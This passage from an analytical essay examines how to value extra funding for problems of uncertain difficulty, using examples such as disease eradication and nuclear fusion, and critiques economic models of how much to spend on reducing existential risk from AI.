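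The 0.1-point figure is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine many worlds that differ in the ways we are uncertain about, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. Readers can assess such estimates for the programme as a whole, but they don't show the shape of the returns curve. Shulman and Thornley say that the best items have better ratios than the whole, which must be true if the items' ratios differ at all, but a donor with $1 million would still need an estimate for a particular item.

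### One guess at the difficulty

A full-solution cost can also make a contribution look decisive when it probably isn't. Suppose other people will spend $1 billion on an all-or-nothing problem, and a group of donors could add another $1 billion. The donors' best guess is that solving the problem will cost $1.5 billion. If they treat that guess as certain, they conclude that the problem will be solved only if they contribute, so they credit themselves with the full value of the solution. If they divide that value equally among the $1.5 billion needed, they credit their $1 billion with two-thirds of it.

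Both answers change once the donors account for their uncertainty. The ranges in the table are log-uniform, so the difficulty is equally likely to fall within any doubling inside a range.

| Belief about the difficulty | Others solve it alone | The extra $1 billion decides | Still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly $1.5 billion | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| $750 million to $3 billion | 21% | 50% | 29% |
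| $150 million to $15 billion | 41% | 15% | 44% |
| $10 million to $100 billion | 50% | 7.5% | 42.5% |

Even if the donors are sure their guess is right to within a factor of two, they have only a 50% chance of making the difference. With the widest range, the chance is 7.5%, the share of the range that a single doubling covers.

A single guess can also make donors dismiss a worthwhile gift. If their best guess had been $3 billion, they would have concluded that their money could achieve nothing, and if it had been $900 million, they would have thought their money unnecessary. In both cases, under the widest range, their money still has a 7.5% chance of deciding the outcome. The expected benefit of the extra $1 billion therefore exceeds its cost if a solution is worth more than about $13 billion.

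Uncertainty affects a lone funder differently. Someone with a budget of $2 billion is sure to solve a problem that certainly costs $1.5 billion, and would lose by switching to an equally valuable problem whose cost is very uncertain. Someone with only $500 million is better off with the uncertain problem, because they can't afford the first one, while a problem that might cost anything from $10 million to $100 billion has a 42.5% chance of costing less than $500 million.

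Single guesses cause a further error when a funder multiplies several of them. Suppose the chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, and a programme would remove a thousandth of the larger risk or half of the smaller one. The average risk is about 5% and the average share removed is about 25%, so multiplying them gives a reduction of 1.3 percentage points. The true expected reduction is 0.03 points, because the programme works well only if the risk is small. Thorstad makes a related criticism of the biosecurity formula, which multiplies separate estimates of the risk and of the future at stake, although a more dangerous world probably has a shorter future.

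### Smallpox and polio

A campaign to eradicate a disease does some good with each infection it prevents. Another benefit comes only at the end, because countries can't safely stop vaccinating until the disease is gone everywhere. If funding stops before then, the campaign can lose its gains.

Smallpox killed perhaps 500 million people in the 20th century before it was eradicated. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the cost of eradication at less than $300 million, or roughly $1.5 billion in 2017 dollars. If the campaign saved only 5 million lives, the average cost was about $300 per life in 2017 dollars. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, after which countries could stop routine vaccination. Counting only the cases in the final year would therefore miss most of the benefit of the last dollars spent.

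Polio has been much harder to eradicate. In 1988, when the disease paralysed an estimated 350,000 people a year, the member states of the World Health Organization set a goal of eradicating it by 2000. By that date countries were reporting fewer than a thousand cases of wild polio a year, a fall of more than 99%, but most of the campaign's spending was still to come. In 2013, after 223 cases the year before, the organisations running the campaign published a $5.5 billion plan to finish by 2018. There were six cases of wild polio in 2021 and 99 in 2024.

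Late spending prevents cases that would otherwise come back, and it gives some chance of ending the disease for good. The 223 cases occurred while countries were vaccinating hundreds of millions of children, and without that work the virus would have returned to places that had eliminated it. Dividing $5.5 billion by 223 gives about $25 million per case, which overstates the cost of preventing a case because it leaves out the cases that vaccination prevented.

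A donor who treated $5.5 billion as the known price of eradication would have made the opposite mistake. If the donor had instead thought that finishing could cost anywhere from $1 billion to $100 billion, with every doubling equally likely, they would have given the plan about a 37% chance of success and not been very surprised when it failed.

The cost of eradicating smallpox was a poor guide to the cost of eradicating polio, which has taken more than ten times as much money, even after adjusting for inflation. Nearly everyone who caught smallpox developed a visible rash, so health workers could find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it. Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can spread widely before anyone notices. The oral vaccine also contains a weakened live virus that can occasionally regain its strength and start new outbreaks. Health workers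 therefore have to keep searching and vaccinating in places with no visible disease, and that work costs nearly as much with six cases as with several hundred.

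## Extra work when others are also working, and when there is a deadline

The polio campaign has many funders, so one donor's gift is unlikely to decide whether it succeeds. If the campaign succeeds, the gift will mainly have made that happen slightly sooner. Extra work can also matter because a solution must be ready by a certain date. For example, programmers had until 1 January 2000 to repair software that stored years as two digits. A repair finished in June 1999 was worth nearly as much as one finished in June 1998, but one finished in June 2000 was worth much less.

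These two effects need different calculations. An asteroid could strike in any year, so finishing a survey a year sooner gives an extra year of protection, which a funder can treat as a yearly benefit. A risk that arrives with a particular event, such as a new technology, has a deadline, so the benefit depends on whether people have done enough work by then.

### A year's benefit against a year's interest

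Cotton-Barratt first considers a problem's only funder, who expects to remain the only one. He thinks this view also suits society as a whole, which pays all the costs and receives all the benefits. The funder can spend a dollar on research today or invest it for a year first. Total research by the end of next year is the same either way. Spending now gives some chance of a solution a year sooner but forgoes a year's interest.

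Let B be the benefit of having the solution for one extra year, i the interest rate, and k/z the chance that the dollar solves the problem this year. Then

value of spending now = kB/z

value of waiting a year = i

and the two are equal when z = kB/i. The constant k measures tractability. If the funder sees a chance p of success by the time total spending reaches y, the log-uniform model gives k = p/ln(y/z).

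Suppose a solution would be worth $1 billion a year, the interest rate is 3%, and k is 1/15. After $500 million of spending, another $1 million has a 0.013% chance of solving the problem this year. That chance is worth $133,000, while holding the money for a year would earn $30,000 in interest, so the funder should spend it now. After $5 billion of spending, the chance is worth only $13,000, and the funder should wait. The break-even point is $2.2 billion of spending, a little over two years of the solution's benefit.

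If k is 1/15, the chance of success is roughly even by the time total spending has risen a thousandfold. If the chance is instead two-thirds by the time total spending has risen a hundredfold, the funder should stop at between four and five years of benefit.

The pause can end if B grows at the same rate as invested money, because the break-even total then grows with it. Yearly spending settles at kB, which is $67 million in the example. Falling research costs are a stronger reason to wait. If the same research became 10% cheaper each year, waiting would be worth about 14% a year instead of 3%, and the break-even total would drop below $500 million.

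The rule assumes that a funder can move research freely from one year to another. A funder can save money for later, but a trained research team that loses its funding may break up. The rule also applies to only one extra dollar at a time, so if a solution had a large minimum cost, following the rule would always mean waiting, even if the whole project were excellent value. Cotton-Barratt partly accounts for this by lowering k when success is currently out of reach, as with sending people to other stars.

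### How much sooner a dollar brings the solution

Most problems have several funders. Suppose the existing funders spend $100 million a year regardless of what a new donor does. A $1 million gift from the new donor brings the solution forward by a hundredth of a year, or about three and a half days. If the existing funders are spending $1 billion a year by the time the solution arrives, the same gift brings it forward by only about nine hours.

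To average over the possible arrival dates, Cotton-Barratt assumes that the field's yearly spending grows at a constant rate and that the difficulty is log-uniform between z and y. The chance of success is then the same every year until total spending reaches y. He also assumes that a year of benefit has the same present value whenever it comes, as it might if the benefit grew with the economy. With R as the field's present yearly spending, the result is

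value of an extra dollar ≈ p × B / (R × ln(y/z)).

A fuller version multiplies this by (1 − z/y), which matters only if y is not much larger than z. The two rules agree, because the formula gives an extra dollar a value of one dollar when yearly spending is at the sole funder's steady level of kB.

The formula no longer includes the growth rate because, under these assumptions, two effects cancel: faster growth makes an early solution more likely, but it also means that a dollar given today brings the solution forward by less. Growth still matters when a funder compares fields by what they have spent so far. If two fields have each spent $100 million in total, one growing by 5% a year now spends about $5 million a year, while one growing by 50% a year spends about $33 million. An extra dollar brings the solution forward seven times as far in the slower-growing field. Yearly spending, which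 the 80,000 Hours score uses, is therefore a better guide than total past spending to the value an extra dollar adds by bringing the solution forward.

### Fusion, year by year

This is the formula behind Cotton-Barratt's estimate of about $22 per dollar for nuclear fusion, which he valued at $1,000 billion a year. He didn't need a growth rate, but adding one shows where the $22 comes from. If spending grows by 5% a year, total spending takes about 94 years to rise a hundredfold, the increase that gives an even chance of success. The chance of success is therefore about 0.53% in each of those years.

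| When the solution arrives | Yearly spending by then | Time gained from an extra $1 billion today | Value of that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | $5 billion | 73 days | $200 billion |
| In 20 years | $13 billion | 28 days | $75 billion |
| In 47 years | $50 billion | 7 days | $20 billion |
| In 94 years | $490 billion | 18 hours | $2 billion |

Multiplying the value for each year by 0.53% and adding up all 94 years gives about $22 billion for the extra $1 billion. Half of that value comes from the first 14 years, although the chance of success in that time is only 7.5%. If engineers knew that fusion would take at least another 20 years, and the chance of success in later years stayed the same, the estimate would fall to about $8 billion.

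The assumption about benefits matters almost as much. If the yearly benefit stayed at $1,000 billion and the funder discounted the future at 3% a year, the estimate would be about $14.

Other funders may also react to extra work, though Cotton-Barratt expects little reaction in the very short term. Over a few years, extra work might attract money by showing that a field is worthwhile. Later, others might spend less because the best opportunities have been taken. If each extra dollar led others to withdraw 50 cents straight away, the fusion estimate would halve to $11. If they instead withdrew a full dollar after 20 years, the extra dollar would still bring forward any solution found before then and keep nearly two-thirds of its value.

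He suggests that his assumptions are usually off by at most a factor of two or three. That seems fair for any one of them, but the errors can compound. If fusion takes at least 20 years, its benefits don't grow, and other funders withdraw 50 cents per dollar, the estimate falls from $22 to about $1.40. Fusion would still be worth funding on those figures, but it would no longer be an obvious bargain.

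An extra dollar also means that the other funders need to spend a dollar less to reach the solution, and they can use that dollar for something else. If it does 80% as much good there as the donor could have done with it, and the interest rate is 3%, the saving adds about 14 cents to the $22. The saving is worth more when a problem is nearly solved. With a 90% chance of success by the time total spending doubles, and the same growth and interest rates, it would be worth about 59 cents per dollar.

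### What everyone will have done by the deadline

If a solution only has to arrive by a certain date, an extra $1 million helps only if the difficulty falls in a narrow gap. It must be more than everyone else will have spent by then, but no more than that sum plus $1 million. Let Z be the total that people expect to have spent by the deadline. In the log-uniform model, for a problem still unsolved after spending of z, the chance that one more unit makes the difference is

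1 / (Z × ln(y/z)).

Spending to date still affects what the funder believes about difficulty, but Z replaces it as the main divisor. A problem that few people work on now may therefore be a poor choice if many people will work on it before the deadline.

Suppose two risks will both arrive in ten years, and removing either could cost anything from $1 million to $10 billion. People have spent $10 million on the first and will spend another $990 million before it arrives. They have spent $50 million on the second and will spend only $50 million more. An extra $1 million has a 0.19% chance of deciding the outcome for the second risk and a 0.014% chance for the first. It is therefore about thirteen times as likely to be decisive for the second risk, even though the first looks five times as neglected today.

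The forecast of other people's spending is often the least reliable estimate here. Interest in a risk can grow quickly after a near miss or frightening news, and a funder who doesn't anticipate that growth will overestimate the value of acting today.

### If the deadline might come early

People often don't know the deadline either. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that this makes preparation for an early deadline more valuable than its probability suggests. If the risk comes early, people will have done less work on it, because they will have had less time and probably less money and fewer workers each year. Each unit of work then adds more to the chance of success, if returns diminish.

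Suppose a risk has a 20% chance of arriving early, when everyone together will have done 10 units of work, and an 80% chance of arriving late, after 100 units. With logarithmic returns, one more unit raises the chance of success by c/10 in the early case and c/100 in the late case, where c is a constant. A unit that helps only in the early case is worth

0.2 × c/10 = 0.020c,

while a unit that helps only in the late case is worth

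0.8 × c/100 = 0.008c.

The early work is worth two and a half times as much, although the early case is a quarter as likely. The two kinds of work would be worth the same if the chance of an early arrival were 1 in 11.

Work that would help in both cases is worth 0.028c. A funder who divided c by the expected total of 82 units would get 0.012c, less than half the correct figure. To get the correct figure, the funder has to calculate the return in each case first and then average the returns.

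This result depends on how quickly returns diminish, as Cotton-Barratt warns. If the marginal return fell with the square root of total work, a unit would do only 3.2 times as much in the early case as in the late one, and work for the late case would be slightly better. If nothing helps until people have done 20 units of work, one more unit in the early case achieves nothing. The advantage of work for the early case also shrinks as people act on the argument, and it would disappear once the total for that case reached 25 units.

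His main application was the safety of AI with roughly human-level general ability. He compared the case where such AI arrives within 20 years of 2015 with the case where it arrives 20 to 70 years after 2015, and asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates.

| Early case compared with late case | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| How likely it is | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
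| How relevant today's work would be | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| How much more a unit adds, because the total is smaller | 10 | 1.4–30 |

Multiplying the medians makes work for the early case 3.3 times as valuable. Multiplying the lowest estimates gives 0.12, and the highest give 153. Each median comes from only five to eight answers, so the 3.3 is little more than a reason to take the early case seriously.

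This calculation assumes that today's work has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, in which a 1% increase in the work done so far leads to 1% more work at every later date. With logarithmic returns, a 1% larger total adds the same chance of success whether the deadline comes early or late, so the early case loses its tenfold advantage. But a unit of work is a larger percentage increase when less has been done already. The median estimate was that the late case had received three times as much work so far, which makes work for the early case 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, times as valuable as work for the late case. He expected the truth to lie between the two models, with neither kind of work much more valuable than the other.

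He also suspected that people avoid preparing for early deadlines because the work will probably look foolish afterwards. If someone spends twenty years on a case with a 1% chance of happening, it will almost certainly not happen, and by then it may seem obvious that it never could have. If many researchers think like this, the early case will get too little work.

### Research now or more resources later

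Working early also has drawbacks. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) argues that specific research done decades before a risk arrives could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done nearer the time. Because of a problem Ord calls nearsightedness, early researchers may choose the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or do work that others would have done anyway or that later tools would have made easy.

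Some early work remains useful however the risk develops. People who train sooner can use their skills for longer, and correcting a movement's direction early wastes less effort. Investing money or recruiting others can also increase the resources available later. Ord thought it plausible that such work could be worth ten times as much if done early, and that an hour of early recruitment could produce a hundred hours of later work. He added that recruitment slows once the most interested people have joined, and that a movement that grows too fast may lose its original aims or collapse.

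Some research also has to be done in sequence, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. A large team hired just before the deadline may therefore be unable to do the work of a small team that started sooner. Ord was least sure of this consideration, because the business examples he knew involved delays of only a couple of years.

In a postscript, Ord accepted Cotton-Barratt's argument as a major further reason to do some direct research early. The example with 10 and 100 units illustrates how the two essays' arguments combine. Suppose that research done now counts in full if the risk arrives early, but only a tenth as much if it arrives late. A unit of research now is then worth 0.0208c, nearly all of it from the early case. A funder who saves the money until shortly before the late date gets nothing in the early case and 0.008c for each unit of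 research the money eventually buys. Saving is therefore better only if the money eventually buys more than 2.6 units of research for each unit it could buy now.

That takes about 20 years at a real return of 5% a year and 32 years at 3%, so ordinary investment is only a modest reason to wait. Recruitment that multiplied resources tenfold would be almost four times as good as research now, as long as it finished before the late date. But if the chance of an early arrival were 50% instead of 20%, even a tenfold gain would only just match research now.

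Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes the case for waiting in more detail. It estimates that effective altruism has grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued, the movement would have 2 to 6 times as many resources by an AI transition in 2035 as by one in 2027. But governments and other funders would also have had longer to join in, so each unit of resources would achieve less.

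Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill conclude that researchers and funders should plan for different dates. A researcher who already knows the subject can start work on the early case at once. A foundation should give more weight to later dates, because returns diminish within a single year's spending. It can't spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, since new organisations and new staff take time to become useful.

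They add that preventing one disaster is worth less if another is likely to spoil the outcome anyway. They roughly estimate that success is worth 30–50% more if the transition comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, so work aimed at 2027 has to remove that much more risk to be equally valuable. They admit that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. The correction is also small compared with the tenfold differences in total work that the early-case argument relies on.

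In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord considers projects that take years to have a real effect. A book takes about five, and he sees a 1 in 5 chance that AI will transform the world sooner than that. The book therefore loses 20% of its expected value, which is less than he had once assumed. He agrees that direct work is more neglected now than it will be later, and says this sometimes matters more than the chance of a project finishing too late.

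Ord recommends that governments and universities prepare more for an early arrival, but suspects that specialists may already be preparing too much for it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he called for a balanced portfolio. This is consistent with the example, in which extra work for the early case is worth most when few others are doing it.

### How fast one large funder should spend

A funder also has to decide how much to spend each year. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled a single funder with $4 billion to spend on making AI safe. Each year the funder can pay for research or for influence over AI developers, and unspent money earns a return. Cook and Corlouer looked for the spending plan with the highest chance of success, averaged over the dates when artificial general intelligence might arrive.

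| Difficulty of making AI safe | Even chance of arrival by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

The figures are approximate shares of the funder's capital to spend each year, averaged over 2022 to 2030. Funders in this field were then spending at most 3%. Compared with a steady 4% a year, the best plan raised the discounted chance of success by 39% for a problem of medium difficulty and a 2030 date, but by less than 2% for a hard problem and a 2050 date.

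In the table, a harder problem calls for faster spending if the date is near and slower spending if it is far away. This happens because Cook and Corlouer assume an S-shaped curve rather than logarithmic returns, so the chance of success rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then slowly again. If the problem is hard and the date is distant, the funder does better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part, but there is no time to do this if the date is near.

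If returns were logarithmic, each tenfold increase in the starting budget would add the same amount to the discounted chance of success. In their results, going from $40 million to $400 million adds about 5 percentage points, going to $4 billion adds another 22, and going to $40 billion adds another 35. The average gain per extra dollar still falls from one step to the next, but by factors of about 2 and 6 instead of the 10 that logarithmic returns would give. An S-shaped curve can also defeat the early-case argument, because an early deadline may leave total work on the flat part at the bottom, where a little more work hardly helps.

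These figures come from the model's inputs and aren't evidence about AI safety itself. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more than that. Cook and Corlouer say the model's biggest weakness is that it handles research by other people poorly. If outsiders do most of the work, which is most likely when the date is far away, the funder's own schedule hardly matters.

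The model also assumes that unspent money grows by 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5%. That growth rate came from an estimate of about $32 billion in effective altruist funds, including $17 billion of Sam Bankman-Fried's wealth. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the month after the paper appeared. A funder who saves money for a late deadline may lose it before then.

A version added at the end of that month drew most of the inputs at random and allowed investments to lose value. The best constant rate was then 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan used about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are more believable than the table's 5–35% because they don't depend on one set of guesses. But the model allows for last-minute spending once the date is clear, and that part of it has a fault. In a discussion of the paper, Cook responded to the criticism that the value of such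 spending seems to depend on the units used for money.

Better knowledge of the date would substantially improve the plan only if it changed the funder's forecast a lot. The follow-up *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook 2022) compares a forecast centred on 2027 with one centred on 2039. A funder who moved from near certainty in the later forecast to near certainty in the earlier one, and changed the spending plan to match, would gain about 40%. A funder who moved the other way would gain about 20%. Shifting the odds between the two forecasts by less than ten percentage points makes almost no difference, so a funder who already gives each about an even chance has little reason to pay for a slightly better estimate.

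## How much to spend on a risk in total

Cook and Corlouer's funder starts with a fixed $4 billion and decides only when to spend it. A government can also decide how much to spend, and it should keep adding money as long as the next dollar's expected benefit exceeds its cost. In the first example, the first, second and third $1 million averted 50, 25 and 12 units of harm. If people value averting each unit at $50,000, the benefits are $2.5 million, $1.25 million and $600,000, so the funder should stop after the second million because the third would cost more than its benefit.

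The rule works when returns fall as spending grows. If a programme has a large set-up cost, the funder also has to compare the best large budget with spending nothing.

The best total to spend depends on the shape of the returns curve. With logarithmic returns, doubling the value at stake doubles the best total. If the marginal return is inversely proportional to the square root of spending, doubling the value at stake quadruples the best total. If each dollar removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk, doubling the value at stake adds only a fixed sum.

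### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the rule to the risk that advanced AI kills everyone. US agencies value a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). He also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during Covid-19 in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Like Shulman and Thornley's, his argument doesn't depend on counting future generations.

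He assumes that spending lowers the risk along this curve:

remaining risk = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, x is the share of income spent, and α sets how well the spending works. As spending rises, the risk falls exponentially from δ₀ towards a floor of (1 − φ) × δ₀.

The best budget then meets the condition

spending ÷ consumption = responsiveness × remaining risk × value of life.

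Responsiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is what people's remaining years are worth to them today, as a multiple of a year's consumption. The equation restates the stopping rule. Its left side is the cost of 1% more spending and its right side is the benefit, both relative to consumption.

Jones's baseline is a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would lower it from 1% to 0.75%. A life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of average consumption. Jones reduces this to about 122 years because a 40-year-old will have fewer years left when the risk arrives and because people discount the future. The best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

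| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
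| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Each doubling of the starting risk adds about 7.5 percentage points to the budget, as the exponential curve implies. Halving the value of a life has the same effect on spending as halving the risk, because only their product matters. Spending is highest when money is moderately effective at reducing the risk, because there is less reason to spend if it works badly, and a smaller sum removes most of the risk if it works very well.

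### The cost of ten years of spending

These figures appear to understate the cost. Jones values each percentage point of risk reduction at $100,000 per person, so lowering the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth about $33,000 per person. But 15.8% of an $85,000 income, paid every year for ten years, comes to about $134,000.

The mismatch seems to come from the model's units. One period in the model lasts ten years, but Jones expresses the value of life in single years of consumption. The calculation therefore includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one year. If the cost of all ten years is included, the first dollar spent in the baseline returns about 42 cents, and the best budget is zero.

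Raising the cost tenfold has the same effect on the best budget as dividing the risk by ten. So with the full cost included, a 5% risk would justify spending 8.3% of GDP a year, and a 10% risk 15.8%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Someone who accepts those estimates and his other assumptions can still defend a very large budget. But his baseline conclusion that a 1% risk is enough no longer holds once the full cost is included.

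### Ten million simulations

Jones doesn't claim to know any of these inputs, so he also solved the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The starting risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the removable share of it from 0% to 100%. Spending a year's GDP would remove 0% to 99% of that share. The value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million, and the risk arrived after 5 to 20 years.

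| Simulation | Average best spending | Share of draws in which zero is best |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 8.1% of GDP | 33.1% |
| One future generation also counts | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Starting risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% |

The working paper dates from March 2025, and Jones gave the same results in slides that August. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said the right amount to spend was "way bigger than anything we're spending now," though he couldn't name an exact figure.

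The 8.1% is an average of 10 million budgets, each of which would be best for a planner who knew the true values. A planner who has to choose one budget before knowing them should average the marginal benefits across the possible cases instead of averaging the best budgets.

For example, using Jones's count of the cost, his approximate formula gives a first-dollar return of $3 in the baseline and $0.60 if the spending is five times less effective. If the two cases are equally likely, the first dollar has an expected return of $1.80, so the planner should spend something, even though a planner who knew the second case was true would spend nothing. If returns fall at the same rate in both cases, the planner should spend about 54% of the best budget for the first case, slightly more than the 50% from averaging the two cases' best budgets.

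The 33.1% therefore isn't the probability that a planner should spend nothing. With Jones's ranges and his way of counting the cost, a planner who had to choose beforehand would spend about 11% of GDP a year instead of 8.1%.

The difference can also go the other way. With every year's cost included, the first dollar returns about 49 cents on average, so the planner would spend nothing, even though spending would still be worthwhile in some individual draws. If the starting risk could be as high as 10%, the same planner would spend about 4% of GDP a year.

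The ranges also matter. Jones treats every value from 0% to 99% as equally likely for the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove. This implies about a 50% chance of removing more than half. A log-uniform distribution between 1% and 99% would put that chance at 15%.

Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York notes in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that people will learn more about the danger as they decide how far to adopt AI. A planner who can learn doesn't have to fix ten years of spending today. In the example with returns of $3 and $0.60, a cheap trial that showed which case was true would let the planner avoid paying for a programme that doesn't work.

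Lashkari also considers people who dislike not knowing the probabilities and choose the action with the best worst case. If they know how well spending works but not the size of the risk, they should plan for the highest risk, which in Jones's model means spending 23.2% of GDP instead of 15.8%. If they are unsure only about how well spending works, they should spend nothing, because in the worst case it achieves nothing.

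### How well the money would work

Nobody has measured how much spending lowers the risk, so Jones relies on assumptions. In his first rough calculation, he supposes that 1% more spending would lower the risk by at least 0.01% of its level, a figure Lashkari marked with two question marks. With a 1% risk and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the condition gives a budget of 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. In the baseline solution, 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.275% of its level, which is the main reason the budget there is almost nine times as large.

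The shape of the curve matters just as much. With Jones's exponential curve, the first $100 billion does only slightly more good per dollar than the next $100 billion. That assumption is pessimistic for a neglected risk, where the first money spent may buy much cheaper improvements.

The table compares Jones's curve with a logarithmic one. On both curves, spending an extra year of US GDP, about $31 trillion, lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The logarithmic curve starts from an invented $100 million of past spending. Both rows include the full cost and use Jones's baseline value of life, at which one percentage point of risk is worth about $38 trillion.

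| Returns | Risk removed by the next $100 billion | Value of that reduction | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.0011 points | $42 billion | Nothing more |
| Logarithmic | 0.14 points | $5.2 trillion | About $750 billion |

Two people could agree exactly about what spending $31 trillion would achieve and still disagree about whether to spend anything. If returns are logarithmic, the best total is about $750 billion, or $75 billion a year for ten years. The yearly figure is close to the $100 billion, or a third of 1% of GDP, that Jones called straightforward to justify in his August slides. The best total depends little on past spending. If people had already spent $1 billion instead of $100 million, it would be about $920 billion, but the value of the next dollar would be only about an eighth as much.

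### How fast a field can absorb money

Jones's curve depends only on total spending, so it makes no difference whether a dollar is spent in the first year or the tenth. In practice, a small field can't use a huge budget immediately. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites an estimate that about 400 people worldwide were working on AI alignment in 2022. At $1 million per researcher per year, 1% of US GDP would pay for 310,000 researchers.

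Suppose the field could make good use of $1 billion in its first year, and that this amount doubled every year. Over ten years it could use about $1 trillion, or roughly 2% of the total in Jones's baseline. Half of that would come in the final year, when much of it might be too late to help. For most of the decade, the speed at which people could train staff and build organisations would limit useful spending, and a higher value of life would not change that limit.

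This limit applies less to measures that reduce risk by giving up output. Most of the 4% of GDP that Americans "spent" on Covid-19 was output they didn't produce, and a country can forgo output much faster than it can train researchers. Slowing AI development would have a similar cost. But Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how fast AI develops. A planner would then have to choose the pace of development and the safety budget together, whereas Jones takes future income as given.

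Extra money might also increase the risk. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) asked how much risk each dollar was supposed to remove. People in the field already accuse one another of making the danger worse, and the commenter feared that a sudden $100 billion a year could do more harm than good. In Jones's model, by contrast, more spending never raises the risk.

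### Who pays and who benefits

A government also has to decide whose benefits to count. If one country lowers the risk of human extinction, every other country gains too. Suppose a country receives a quarter of the world's benefit and counts only that. With logarithmic returns, it would stop spending once the world's total reached a quarter of the amount that is best for everyone. If other countries had already spent that much, it would spend nothing.

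Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, uses asteroid defence to test what governments are willing to pay. She estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion to halve a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million that an asteroid would devastate the country. Over ten years, this reduction in risk saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation, at about $0.75 million each. Jones's figure per life, after allowing for the years people will already have lived, is $7.5 million.

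Her calculation gives an average cost per life saved. If returns diminished, the last dollar saved fewer lives than the average dollar, so the government was willing to pay more than $0.75 million per life. She acknowledges this, and still thinks spending was probably low by the usual standard. She also counts only ten years of protection. If the reduction in risk lasts longer, the cost per life was even lower.

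Chevalier suggests several explanations. Voters may find small probabilities hard to judge, countries may rely on one another's spending, or people may consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Only the last would lower the right budget for the world, while the first two would explain why governments spend less than that budget. She thinks both of these problems could be worse with AI, because the chance of disaster is subjective and uncertain and because developing AI brings countries immediate economic gains.

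How much to spend also depends on what else the money could do. Jones compares safety spending with ordinary consumption. Another commenter on the forum post noted that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, a two-thousandth of $10 million. A donor choosing between those charities and AI safety should therefore require much more benefit per dollar from safety spending than Jones does. A government spending hundreds of billions of dollars couldn't rely on the $5,000 figure, because the cheapest opportunities to save lives would run out.

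### The most people would pay

Growiec and Prettner ask how much people would give up to eliminate the risk. They compare a future in which AI makes the economy grow quickly and is certain to be safe with one in which it might also cause extinction. They find the share of consumption people could give up every year, forever, in the safe future and still be as well off as with the risk.

Their lowest estimates use logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. For a chance p of immediate extinction, their method gives

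share given up = 1 − e^(−p × (ln C₀ + g/r)),

where g is the growth rate, r is the discount rate, and C₀ is today's consumption as a multiple of the level at which life would have no value. With a 10% chance of extinction, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption. Growth of 1.75% a year would still justify 68%, so most of this willingness to pay doesn't depend on an AI boom.

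The result also depends on the level of poverty at which life would lose its value. The published figures imply that C₀ is about 47,000. If C₀ were 100, people would give up 77% instead of 87.5%, so the answer stays high even when this assumption changes greatly.

These percentages are upper limits on a budget. Growiec and Prettner don't model how well spending works, so their results can't show when more spending stops being worthwhile. Even people willing to pay 87.5% of their consumption for certain safety would have no reason to pay for a programme that has no effect. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is investing far too little in AI safety. That may well be right, but it also depends on whether the next dollar would reduce the risk by enough to justify spending it.

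Their figures also assume that nobody can stop the development of AI. If extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer, which Growiec and Prettner think is realistic, people would give up almost all their consumption to remove the risk. But in the same case, even perfectly safe AI would add only about 0.28% to total welfare, so people would refuse to develop AI if the chance of immediate extinction were higher than that. If they could refuse, they would lose far less by doing so than by giving up nearly all consumption to make AI safe.

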